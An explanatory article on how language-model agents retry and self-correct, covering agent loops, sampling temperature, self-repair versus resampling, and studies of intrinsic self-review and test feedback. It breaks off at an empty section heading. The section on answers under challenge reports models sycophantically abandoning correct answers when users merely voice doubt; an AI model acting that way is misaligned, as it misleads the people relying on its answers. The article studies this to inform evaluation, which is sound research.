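# Self-correction from environment feedback and retry loops in language-model agents

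## What happens when an agent fails and tries again?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by letting a large language model use tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. At each step, the model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the result helps determine the next action. People use these agents to fix bugs, administer computers, look things up and operate business software.

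Many of an agent's actions fail. For example, a command may contain a wrong file name, a test may not pass, or a server may not answer. Most agents then try again, on the assumption that the failure has supplied useful information. Engineers call this retrying, but the word covers several procedures that differ in how they work and how likely they are to succeed.

### The agent loop

The language model in an agent only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, sends it a prompt, runs the actions specified in the model's output, and determines what text the model receives next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Whether an agent recovers from an error also depends on both.

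*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model outputs a final message, which may be after hundreds of calls. The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method that interleaves written reasoning with actions and the observations they return.

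The growing record of actions and results is the transcript. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the loop compactly. If *C*ₜ is the text that the harness has put together at step *t*, *a*ₜ the action and *o*ₜ the observation that comes back, then

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *C*ₜ)  and  *C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here π is the model's probability distribution over possible actions, and ⊕ stands for appending to the transcript. π has no subscript because the model's parameters stay fixed during the run and only the text changes. Bolin explains that Codex resends the entire history with every request, and the server need not keep any of it in between. An agent has access to a past mistake only while it remains in the prompt. When the history approaches the limit of the context window, which is the maximum length of text the model can handle at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version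 that may omit details of an early failure.

### A short example

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a Python function, `mean(values)`, which crashes on an empty list when it should return 0. The function has one line: `return sum(values) / len(values)`. (The example is invented.)

1. The model requests the file, and the harness appends its contents to the transcript.
2. The model requests an edit that inserts `if values is None: return 0` above the existing line. The harness writes the change to disk and appends a confirmation.
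3. The model requests a test run. The harness runs the tests and appends the output: the test for empty lists has failed with `ZeroDivisionError: division by zero`.
4. The harness sends the model the whole transcript and waits for the next action.

The edit was wrong because Python does not treat an empty list as `None`. The new condition is false for an empty list, so the program still reaches the division. The error message gives only the line that crashed and the type of error, so the model has to work out the cause itself.

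The model may next write `if not values: return 0`, which covers the empty list, so the tests pass and the agent reports that it has finished. Or the model may submit the `is None` edit again, possibly with a reworded comment, and get the same error. The transcript then holds two copies of both the faulty edit and the error, and the model chooses its next action from that text. The agent loop itself does nothing to favour a correct edit over a repeated one.

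The failed edit also exists both as text in the transcript and as a line in the file, and the harness can remove either without touching the other. In Anthropic's terminology for testing agents, the transcript is the record of a run and the outcome is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with the agent saying that a flight has been booked, while the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

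### Greedy decoding and temperature

Whether the model repeats its edit depends partly on how the software turns probabilities into text. A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on measuring the reliability of code-writing agents, gives the standard account of how the software then chooses a token. Under greedy decoding, also known as temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same output. At higher temperatures, it draws at random from the distribution. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, so less probable tokens are chosen more often.

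A token with probability *p* at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*. Suppose the model in the example has just written `if`, and at temperature 1 it gives a 70 percent probability to `values`, which begins the faulty condition, and 30 percent to `not`, which begins the correct one. The model would choose `not` in about 40 percent of draws at temperature 2 and about 16 percent at temperature 0.5. Under greedy decoding it would never choose `not`, however many times the harness retries.

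A deterministic model that receives the same text returns the same action, so deleting a failed attempt and asking again, as many people would, doesn't help. Gumaan tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with 24 simulated office tasks and greedy decoding. With the ordinary transcript, 31 percent of the model's failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed in the same run. When the harness deleted each failed step before the next attempt, the share rose to 80 percent, because the deletion restored the text that had produced the failure. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for a large model, and Gumaan notes that random sampling would have introduced the missing variation.

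Perfect determinism is rare outside a laboratory. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial model services give varying answers even at temperature 0. The main reason, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that the number of requests the hardware processes together varies with server load. Some recent models do not let developers set the temperature. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a developer specifies. OpenRouter documents the same for Claude Sonnet 5. Developers therefore cannot request greedy decoding from these models. But random sampling only partly protects an agent from repeating a mistake. If a model puts 99 percent of its probability on a wrong action, sampling at temperature 1 will produce that action 99 times in 100.

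### Four procedures that share a name

The table sets out four things that people mean by "retrying", with the example at the point where the test has just failed.

| Procedure | What the model receives before the next attempt | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical action | Possibly nothing, since the harness can repeat the action by itself | The same test runs again on the same code |
| Self-repair | The task, the failed attempt and usually the feedback on it | The model gets its `is None` edit and the `ZeroDivisionError`, with a request for a corrected version |
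| Resampling | The original prompt only | The model starts again from the programmer's request and the original file |
| Clean restart | The transcript with the failed attempt removed | The model gets the request and the file contents it has already read, without the edit or the error |

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) defines self-repair as a four-step process. A model writes a program from a specification. The harness runs the program against a set of tests and collects an error message, which contains either the crash or an example input that produced the wrong output. The same model or another one then writes a short explanation of the fault. The programming model receives the specification, the failed program, the error and the explanation, and writes a new version. The paper compares this process with resampling, in which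 the same model generates more programs independently from the original specification and the harness tests each one. Since repair also uses model calls, the comparison is made at an equal number of generated programs. Comparing the result of five repairs with a single first attempt would not show whether repair works better than generating five more programs from scratch.

Resampling and clean restart are equivalent for a single-step task but differ in long runs. When an agent fails at its thirtieth action, the previous twenty-nine may have been useful. A clean restart keeps the record of those actions, while resampling discards it. However, any changes the failed attempt made to the environment also remain in place after a clean restart. If the harness deletes an edit from the transcript but leaves it in the file, the model works from an inaccurate description of the file.

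*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) defines the clean restart mathematically. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀. If it fails, it stays in the prompt and "contaminates" it, so every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability *p*₁. A clean restart removes the failed attempt and returns the probability to *p*₀. Clean restarts always help in this model because Yang assumes that *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀. That assumption needs to be tested for each agent. Gumaan's small model did no better at its tasks after clean restarts than with the failures left in the prompt.

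### Feedback and verifiers

A second attempt can also differ in where its information comes from. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model revising its answer without external feedback. The model answers a question, is prompted to review that answer and write feedback, then answers again with its own feedback in view. The coding agent would be doing this if it reconsidered its `is None` edit before running any tests. As the title suggests, the models of 2023 did this badly.

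In the example, by contrast, the `ZeroDivisionError` was environment feedback, because it came from the Python interpreter and the model's reasoning could not change it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, groups such feedback with other outside sources such as search engines, human comments, stronger models and the known correct answer. These sources differ considerably in quality, and a working programmer usually lacks the correct answer that a benchmark provides. Still, the boundary between correction from outside feedback and intrinsic correction is fairly sharp. A written "thought" in the sense of *ReAct* does not affect the environment or return an observation, so an agent gains no new evidence by deliberating between actions, however long it does so.

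A verifier is anything that judges whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test suite, a compiler, or a person who checks the result. Coding agents have an unusually good supply of verifiers. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. According to Anthropic's description, a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before. The harness can use a test run to determine whether the attempt succeeded and so whether to stop. The run often also provides information about what went wrong, which can shape the next attempt. Resampling needs only the pass-or-fail result, while self-repair depends on the information about what went wrong and the model's ability to use it.

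The usual measure of repeated attempts, pass@k, is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In an example from Anthropic, an agent with a 75 percent success rate gets all of three attempts right about 42 percent of the time. Its pass@3, the chance that at least one of the three is right, is about 98 percent. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), an early source for the measure, describes it as the score of the best of *k* samples when an oracle that already knows the tests chooses among them. A user without a verifier may have one correct answer among three and no way to tell which it is.

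The same paper shows that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Random variation makes a single attempt less likely to succeed because it pulls the model away from its best guess, but it helps over many attempts because it makes them differ. For this reason, Olausson and colleagues ran all their models at 0.8. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which fits resampling but not an agent that keeps its failures in the transcript, since each of its attempts depends on the earlier ones.

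### Transient and persistent faults

Repeating a failed action unchanged is sometimes the right response. When a network connection times out or a busy service rejects a request, the same request may succeed a minute later. These faults are called transient because their cause lies outside the request and goes away by itself. For example, Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) warn that customers can get 429 errors after sharply increasing their use of the service. The normal response to a transient fault is to wait and resend the request, which a harness can do without calling the model.

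A persistent fault lies in the request and lasts until the request changes. For example, according to *Claude Opus 4.7*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud service AWS, a request that turns on the model's extended reasoning in the older way, with a fixed token budget, returns a 400 error. Resending the same request will return the same error. Gumaan built mistakes he considered typical of small models into his test tasks, and all of them are persistent faults: a missing argument, a renamed argument, a plural tool name, a date in everyday format, and a contact who does not exist. The `is None` edit is also a persistent fault.

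Error codes make the distinction easy in these cases, but many error messages don't make it clear. A database query that times out may have run while the database was busy, or it may be too large ever to finish. One identical retry is an easy way to find out, but a tenth is hard to justify. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents in use at Meta, treats making the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row as a key sign of a loop. Its classifier found loops in about 5 percent of runs.

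When a fault is persistent, the next attempt has to be different, but many different attempts are also wrong. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports an experiment that restarted coding agents with a fresh context. The restarts changed how the runs failed but did not raise the number that succeeded. Of the 38 usable failed patches, 37 were distinct, so the agents were not writing the same patch over and over. Evaluating a retry therefore means checking both whether it differs from the last attempt and whether it differs in the right direction.

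## Can a language model correct itself without outside information?

An agent sometimes has no test to run, such as when it answers a question from memory or drafts an edit before the harness has executed anything. The model can then check its work only by rereading its own text, which is called intrinsic self-correction. This takes only a few more model calls, but it can also turn right answers into wrong ones, so it improves accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils.

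### The accuracy condition

Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right at the first attempt. A review then spoils a share *r* of the right answers and fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones. Accuracy after the review is

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

which is higher than *a* only when (1 − *a*)*c* > *a*·*r*.

If a model answers 1,000 questions with 90 percent accuracy, and a review spoils 3 percent of the right answers, the model loses 27 of its 900 right answers. To raise accuracy, the review must fix more than 27 of the 100 wrong ones, so *c* must exceed 0.27. If the model were right half the time, any *c* above 0.03 would be enough. At 99 percent accuracy, the same review would spoil about 30 right answers, and accuracy would fall even if it fixed all 10 wrong ones.

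Rearranging the condition gives *a* < *c*/(*c* + *r*). The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. A review with those two rates helps a model that starts below it and harms a model that starts above it. Knowing that a model can fix some of its mistakes is therefore not enough to tell whether review will improve its accuracy, because the result also depends on *a* and *r*.

### Prompted review in the models of 2023

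Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on three sets of questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, and the models had to answer these from memory. After its first answer, each model went through two rounds of review and revision without being told whether it had been right.

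The table gives the percentage of right answers at the first attempt, after one review and after two.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 | 26.0 → 25.0 → 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 | 49.0 → 49.0 → 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2-70b | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 | – |

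No model ended with higher accuracy than it started with, though some of the losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4-Turbo answered a sample of 200 questions per task, so its final loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K is only three questions. Llama-2's loss of 25 points on a sample of the same size is more meaningful, as is GPT-3.5's loss on CommonSenseQA, where one review halved its accuracy across 1,221 questions.

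The wording of the review prompt explains part of the drop in accuracy. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues used an instruction to find problems with the answer, which presupposes that there are some. For GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, they tried three prompts with more neutral wording. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K after one review ranged from 43.5 to 58.0 percent depending on the prompt, below the 62.0 percent it scored before review.

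GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues conclude that these models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Their intuitive explanation for the losses is that a well-written first prompt should already produce the model's best answer, while a review prompt adds text but no evidence. The second answer therefore depends partly on the question and partly on the hint that something may be wrong.

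### Why earlier studies reported gains

Two methods from 2023, Reflexion and RCI, had produced large improvements on the same benchmarks. Huang and colleagues traced those improvements to the stopping rule. The software compared each answer with the known correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched. The model therefore never reviewed a right answer and could not change it to a wrong one, so *r* was zero and correcting any wrong answers (*c* above zero) raised accuracy. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent, and GPT-4's rose from 82.0 to 85.5 percent.

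On multiple-choice questions, the stopping rule reveals much of the answer. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, point out that a very simple program can solve a question with *n* options within *n* − 1 rejections by never repeating an answer. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and Huang and colleagues allowed two rounds of review. Guessing at random among the four untried options would, on average, correct half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers in two guesses. This would raise its accuracy to about 88 percent, close to what it achieved by reviewing. The same method would raise GPT-4's accuracy to 91 percent, above the 85.5 percent it reached by reviewing.

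Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task from Self-Refine, another 2023 method, a model had to write a text that used all of 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt did not clearly say that every word had to appear, and this requirement came up only in the review step. With these prompts, GPT-3.5's coverage of the words rose from 53.0 to 61.1 percent after review. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, coverage was 81.8 percent at the first attempt and fell to 75.1 percent after the same review.

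One round of self-review takes three model calls, which could instead produce three independent answers for a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a related method, multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, a debate that used nine responses reached 83.0 percent accuracy, while a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2. They did not compare voting directly with self-review, but a vote among three answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7 to 82.5 percent, while three calls of self-review lowered the accuracy of a slightly later version from 75.9 to 75.1.

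*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, which covers research up to May 2024, uses these objections to set requirements for a fair test. The model's first answer must be the best it can produce with the available information, and the review must not use anything that a real user would lack. By that standard, the survey found no study in which a prompted model reliably corrected itself on general tasks. The exceptions were a few tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

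### Finding an error and correcting it

A model may fail to improve its answer because it missed the error, or because it found the error but couldn't fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the two abilities separately. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four of the puzzles, human annotators without special expertise marked the first faulty step, and they agreed almost perfectly.

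The models, which had to name the first faulty step or answer that there was none, did much worse. GPT-4 scored highest, with 52.9 percent overall, while GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 14.8 percent at best. When the prompt had the models reason in writing about each step in turn, they did considerably worse on solutions that contained no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every additional call gives the model another chance to report an error, whether or not there is one. A more thorough review can therefore raise *r* along with *c*.

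Tyen and colleagues tested correction using the true location of the mistake. The harness deleted the faulty step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 generated that step again at temperature 1, with up to eight tries to produce something different from the original. The model then completed the solution at temperature 0.

In the puzzles about swapped objects, restarting from the true location of the mistake corrected 43.9 percent of the wrong answers and made 6.7 percent of the right ones wrong. (A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.) Restarting from a random step corrected 20.4 percent of the wrong answers, so nearly half of the corrections might have come from resampling alone. Across all five puzzles, restarting from the true location corrected between 18 and 44 percent of wrong answers, and restarting from a random location corrected between 5 and 22 percent.

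Tyen and colleagues calculate what the rates for the swapped-objects puzzle would mean for models with other starting accuracies. A model that was right half the time would rise to 68.6 percent, while one that was right 99 percent of the time would fall to 92.8 percent. The break-even accuracy is about 87 percent. This figure is rough because the set contained only 45 solutions with a right answer for this puzzle, and the 6.7 percent that became wrong amounts to three solutions.

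The true location of a mistake is also outside information, and a user would not normally have it. In simulations, restarts gained more than they lost on most of the puzzles once the location was correct about 60 to 70 percent of the time. A small model that Tyen and colleagues trained to find mistakes beat PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles, but its accuracy never exceeded 38 percent.

### When checking looks easier than solving

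The hope for self-review rests partly on an idea from computer science, that many problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. In graph colouring, a standard example, each point in a network must be given one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding such a colouring can be very hard, but a short program can check a proposed one by going through the connections.

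Stechly and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could use this difference. They gave it 100 graph-colouring problems and 100 problems in each of three other domains. Game of 24 requires combining four numbers into an expression that equals 24, Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld in disguised vocabulary. GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate prompt asked it to judge and criticise that solution. This repeated until GPT-4 accepted an answer or reached 15 rounds. For comparison, a program checked GPT-4's proposals while the harness sent the original prompt up to 15 times, with no record of earlier failures.

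| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as its own checker | Program as checker, 15 fresh attempts | Valid solutions that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid solutions. Its criticisms often cited connections that did not exist in the graph. It judged 72.4 percent of 500 proposals correctly, but 382 of them were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 76.4 percent. In Game of 24, GPT-4 correctly calculated the value of 81.6 percent of valid expressions but accepted only 79.1 percent of them, so it sometimes calculated the value correctly and still rejected the expression.

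Blocksworld is an exception to the general failure of self-correction: GPT-4's accuracy rose by 15 points when it reviewed its own plans. Its initial accuracy was only 40 percent and it rejected few valid plans, so review could fix more plans than it spoiled. Accuracy was higher still when GPT-4 made repeated fresh attempts and a reliable checker tested them.

These puzzles also show that majority voting fails when the correct answer isn't the most common one. In the four domains, voting among 15 answers was 6, 14, 42 and 4 percent accurate, about the same as a single attempt.

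### Answers under challenge

In everyday use, a model is often asked to reconsider because a user doubts its answer. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) studied this in the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then replied with one of five challenges. On average, the models changed 46 percent of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 points. Every model lost accuracy, with an average loss of 35.1 points for Claude V1.3 and 6.4 for GPT-4.

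None of the challenges contained evidence about the question, but "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Much of the drop therefore comes from sycophancy, the tendency of a model to align its answers with what the user seems to believe. Accuracy still fell with the plainer question, which is closer to simply asking the model to review its answer.

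All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers and 10.4 percent of its right ones, so a change was evidence that the original answer was wrong. But 88.4 percent of GPT-4's original answers were right. Even if every wrong answer it changed had become right, it would have gained about 3.5 percentage points and lost about 9.2 from changing right answers.

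### Training a model to review its own answers

These results come from models that received a review prompt but had no special training for it. Laban and colleagues found that training can help. After they fine-tuned Mistral-7b, a small open model, on artificial conversations of the same kind, it lost 60 percent less accuracy when challenged. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) obtained a clear net gain in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*.

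Kumar and colleagues started from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 52.6 to 41.4 percent when it reviewed its answers. Fine-tuning the model on examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one brought little improvement, for two reasons. The model learned to make few or no changes at its second attempt. It also learned to correct the kinds of mistakes in its training examples, but the mistakes it made after training were different. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, also led to few or no changes, because a model can earn the full reward by improving its first answer and then leaving it alone.

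Their method, SCoRe, trains in two stages. In the first, the model receives a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. This breaks the habit of simply repeating the first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and α is a positive constant. Fixing a wrong answer therefore earns α, spoiling a right one loses α, and leaving the result unchanged earns nothing. Training requires the correct answers, but the trained model reviews its work without them.

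Kumar and colleagues report fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all problems. Dividing the fixed share by the share of first answers that were wrong gives *c*, and dividing the spoiled share by the share that were right gives *r*. The coding results are for an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The model never saw the tests.

| Model and task | First answer | *r* | *c* | After review | Break-even accuracy |
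|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 52.6% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 41.4% | 24% |
| The same with SCoRe | 60.0% | 2.3% | 14.5% | 64.4% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, coding | 53.7% | 9.1% | 17.1% | 56.7% | 65% |
| The same with SCoRe | 52.4% | 5.7% | 31.9% | 64.6% | 85% |

In mathematics, nearly all of SCoRe's improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of all problems where this happened fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent, while the share where a wrong answer was corrected rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent. The high initial rate of 15.8 percent may be partly due to the review prompt, which said that there might be an error in the solution. In coding, the larger change was in *c*.

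The third row contains another exception to the 2023 findings. Gemini 1.0 Pro's score rose by three points when it reviewed its own code, without special training or code execution. The gain was not robust, because the prompts from Self-Refine lowered the same model's score to 52.5 percent.

For SCoRe on mathematics problems, reviewing solutions also helped more than generating additional independent ones. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 independent solutions and reviewing each once raised it by 10.5 points. However, Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of review, and they warn that later rounds may work less well. The test problems were also of the same kind as the training problems.

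### Revision in the middle of an answer

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often revise as they go, writing "Wait" or "Hold on" and then trying a different approach. It is hard to compare their answers before and after revision, since the model may give only one final answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) examined why models not trained to reason this way rarely interrupt themselves.

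Tsui planted the same error in two places. In one version the user states that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, those words stand at the start of the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. The Self-Correction Blind Spot is the share of its correcting ability that the model loses in the second case:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer ÷ accuracy after the same error from the user)

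Tsui measured how much less often language models reach the right answer when an error is in their own text than when it comes from the user. This relative drop, called the blind spot, averaged about 65 percent across 14 open models, none of them a reasoning model. For example, a model that was right in 80 percent of cases when the error came from the user, but in 28 percent when it was in its own text, would have a blind spot of 65 percent. The errors ranged from trivial sums to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Among commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4 percent.

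The blind spot likely comes from the text used to train the models for conversation. In five such datasets, the median example contained no correction words like "Wait" or "However", while in two datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76 percent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent without fine-tuning.

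Adding "Wait" to every answer would still be risky. Every answer in this benchmark contains an error, so the improvement applies only to *c*. In ordinary use most answers may be right, and adding "Wait" would prompt the model to reconsider those too.

Models also catch planted errors more easily than real ones. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented each as the user's. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. A model can therefore correct some of the errors it misses in its own output when they are attributed to the user. But most remained uncorrected either way, which agrees with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models struggle to recognise mistakes.

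### Does the original claim still hold?

There is good evidence that prompting the models of 2023 and 2024 to review their own answers did not improve their reasoning. Separate groups found that it reduced performance in school mathematics, general knowledge and graph colouring, with only occasional gains, such as GPT-4's in Blocksworld. This finding does not hold for language models in general, because a model trained with SCoRe improved its answers by reviewing them without outside information.

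It is less clear how far this applies to the frontier models of 2026. The newest commercial model whose self-correction these experiments measured is Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, and the blind spot does not show how often a model changes right answers to wrong ones. Reasoning models have had far more training in revising their answers, so the rates measured in 2023 are a poor guide to theirs. The accuracy condition still applies to them, and it becomes stricter as models improve. If a model is right 98 percent of the time, a review that makes more than about 2 percent of its right answers wrong cannot improve its accuracy, even if the review fixes every mistake.

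How well self-correction works also depends on the task. According to *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, review works better when an answer splits into parts that the model can check one at a time, such as the entries in a list of capital cities. The kind of step also matters a lot. In Tyen and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-4 reasoned about each step in turn and gave the correct verdict on 90.7 percent of solutions about swapped objects, where each step records one swap, but on only 10.3 percent of solutions to logical deduction puzzles.

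Naming a specific standard in the prompt also helps. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B questions that invite stereotyped answers when the correct answer is "unknown". On questions about age, the share of its answers that were unbiased rose from 58.6 to 87.0 percent over rounds in which the prompt told it to avoid bias. This result is open to Huang and colleagues' objection about incomplete first prompts, since the same instruction might have worked from the start. The model may also have improved just by following the instruction, without detecting any error of its own. In a related test on toxic language, it made many of its responses less toxic but was less reliable at identifying the less toxic of two responses.

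A specific standard could help the coding agent from the previous section in the same way. Asking the model to review the `is None` edit gives it nothing to check the edit against, but asking what the function returns for an empty list directs it to the faulty line. The model can still get the answer wrong, whereas running the test would give a definite answer.

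## How much do error messages and test results help?

A test run gives the harness a pass or fail result, and it can also give the model details of the failure. Many studies compare a whole repair loop with a single attempt, which doesn't separate the benefit of those details from the benefit of having more attempts and a test to identify one that passes.

### Early successes

Three methods from 2023 gave evidence that feedback helps. In one of them, Self-Debugging, a model reads the result of running its program, explains the program in words and then rewrites it. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested the method mainly on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI that shares its name with the later agent. On two tasks with unit tests, translating C++ into Python and writing short Python functions, Self-Debugging raised accuracy by up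 to 12 percentage points over the same model without debugging. On database queries, which had no tests, the gain was 2 to 3 points.

In Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a short note after each failure on what went wrong, and the harness adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. On HumanEval, GPT-4 ran its programs against tests it had written itself and reached 91 percent, compared with 80 percent when it answered once. Huang and colleagues objected that Reflexion's question-answering experiments used the known correct answer to determine when to stop. That objection does not apply to the HumanEval result, where the model's own tests determined when to stop.

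CRITIC (Gou et al., 2023) extends the idea beyond code. The model checks a factual answer with a search engine or a calculation with a Python interpreter, writes a critique based on the results, and revises its answer. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose by 7.7 points. Without the tools, the critiques helped little and sometimes lowered the score.

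CRITIC's comparison is good evidence that outside information matters for factual questions. The Reflexion figure is harder to interpret because it compares a loop of several attempts with a single answer, so it includes whatever GPT-4 would have gained from trying several times. Chen, Lin and colleagues used a tougher comparison for Self-Debugging and reported that it could match models that generated more than ten times as many candidate programs. Later studies matched the budgets more systematically and found much smaller gains or none.

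### Repair against fresh samples

Olausson and colleagues based the comparison on what they call a repair tree. Its root is the task, for which the model first writes *n* independent programs. Each failed program then branches into *m* repairs, each with its own explanation of the fault. The full tree contains *n* + *nm* programs, so the fair baseline is the same model writing *n* + *nm* programs from scratch. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's 13-billion-parameter Code Llama. The problems came from HumanEval and from APPS, a harder collection that includes interview and competition questions.

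On 300 APPS problems, repair worked better for GPT-4 with more initial programs and fewer repairs of each. Ten initial programs with one repair each gave a pass rate 5 percent higher than twenty programs sampled without repair. Two initial programs with ten repairs each gave a pass rate 3 percent lower than twenty-two programs sampled without repair. Both figures are relative differences, not percentage points. Olausson and colleagues explain that a larger set of initial programs is more likely to include one that is nearly correct, which a repair can then fix.

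Even the best repair trees brought modest gains of up to 8 percent for GPT-4 on APPS and up to 10 percent for Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally on APPS overall, but up to 34 percent on the benchmark's competition problems. It is hard to predict when repair will work better than starting again, because a model usually repairs programs most successfully on problems it can also solve with a fresh attempt.

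In a second set of experiments, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 repaired programs using a stronger model's explanations of the faults. At every budget tested, this worked better than using their own explanations or drawing fresh samples. A weaker model can therefore use a good explanation, but the arrangement may not be efficient, since the stronger model could have written the program itself.

People explained the failures in GPT-4's programs better than GPT-4 did. Sixteen participants wrote two explanations for each of 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then generated 25 repairs from each explanation. The table gives the share of repairs that passed all the tests.

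| Source of the explanation | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Human programmers | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

The human explanations helped most, in relative terms, on the hardest problems. Only 2 of the 80 included explicit Python or pseudocode that GPT-4 could copy. Olausson and colleagues judged 7 of the 80 human explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. The participants also proposed large changes of approach somewhat more often than GPT-4, and some wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

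### A placebo for test output

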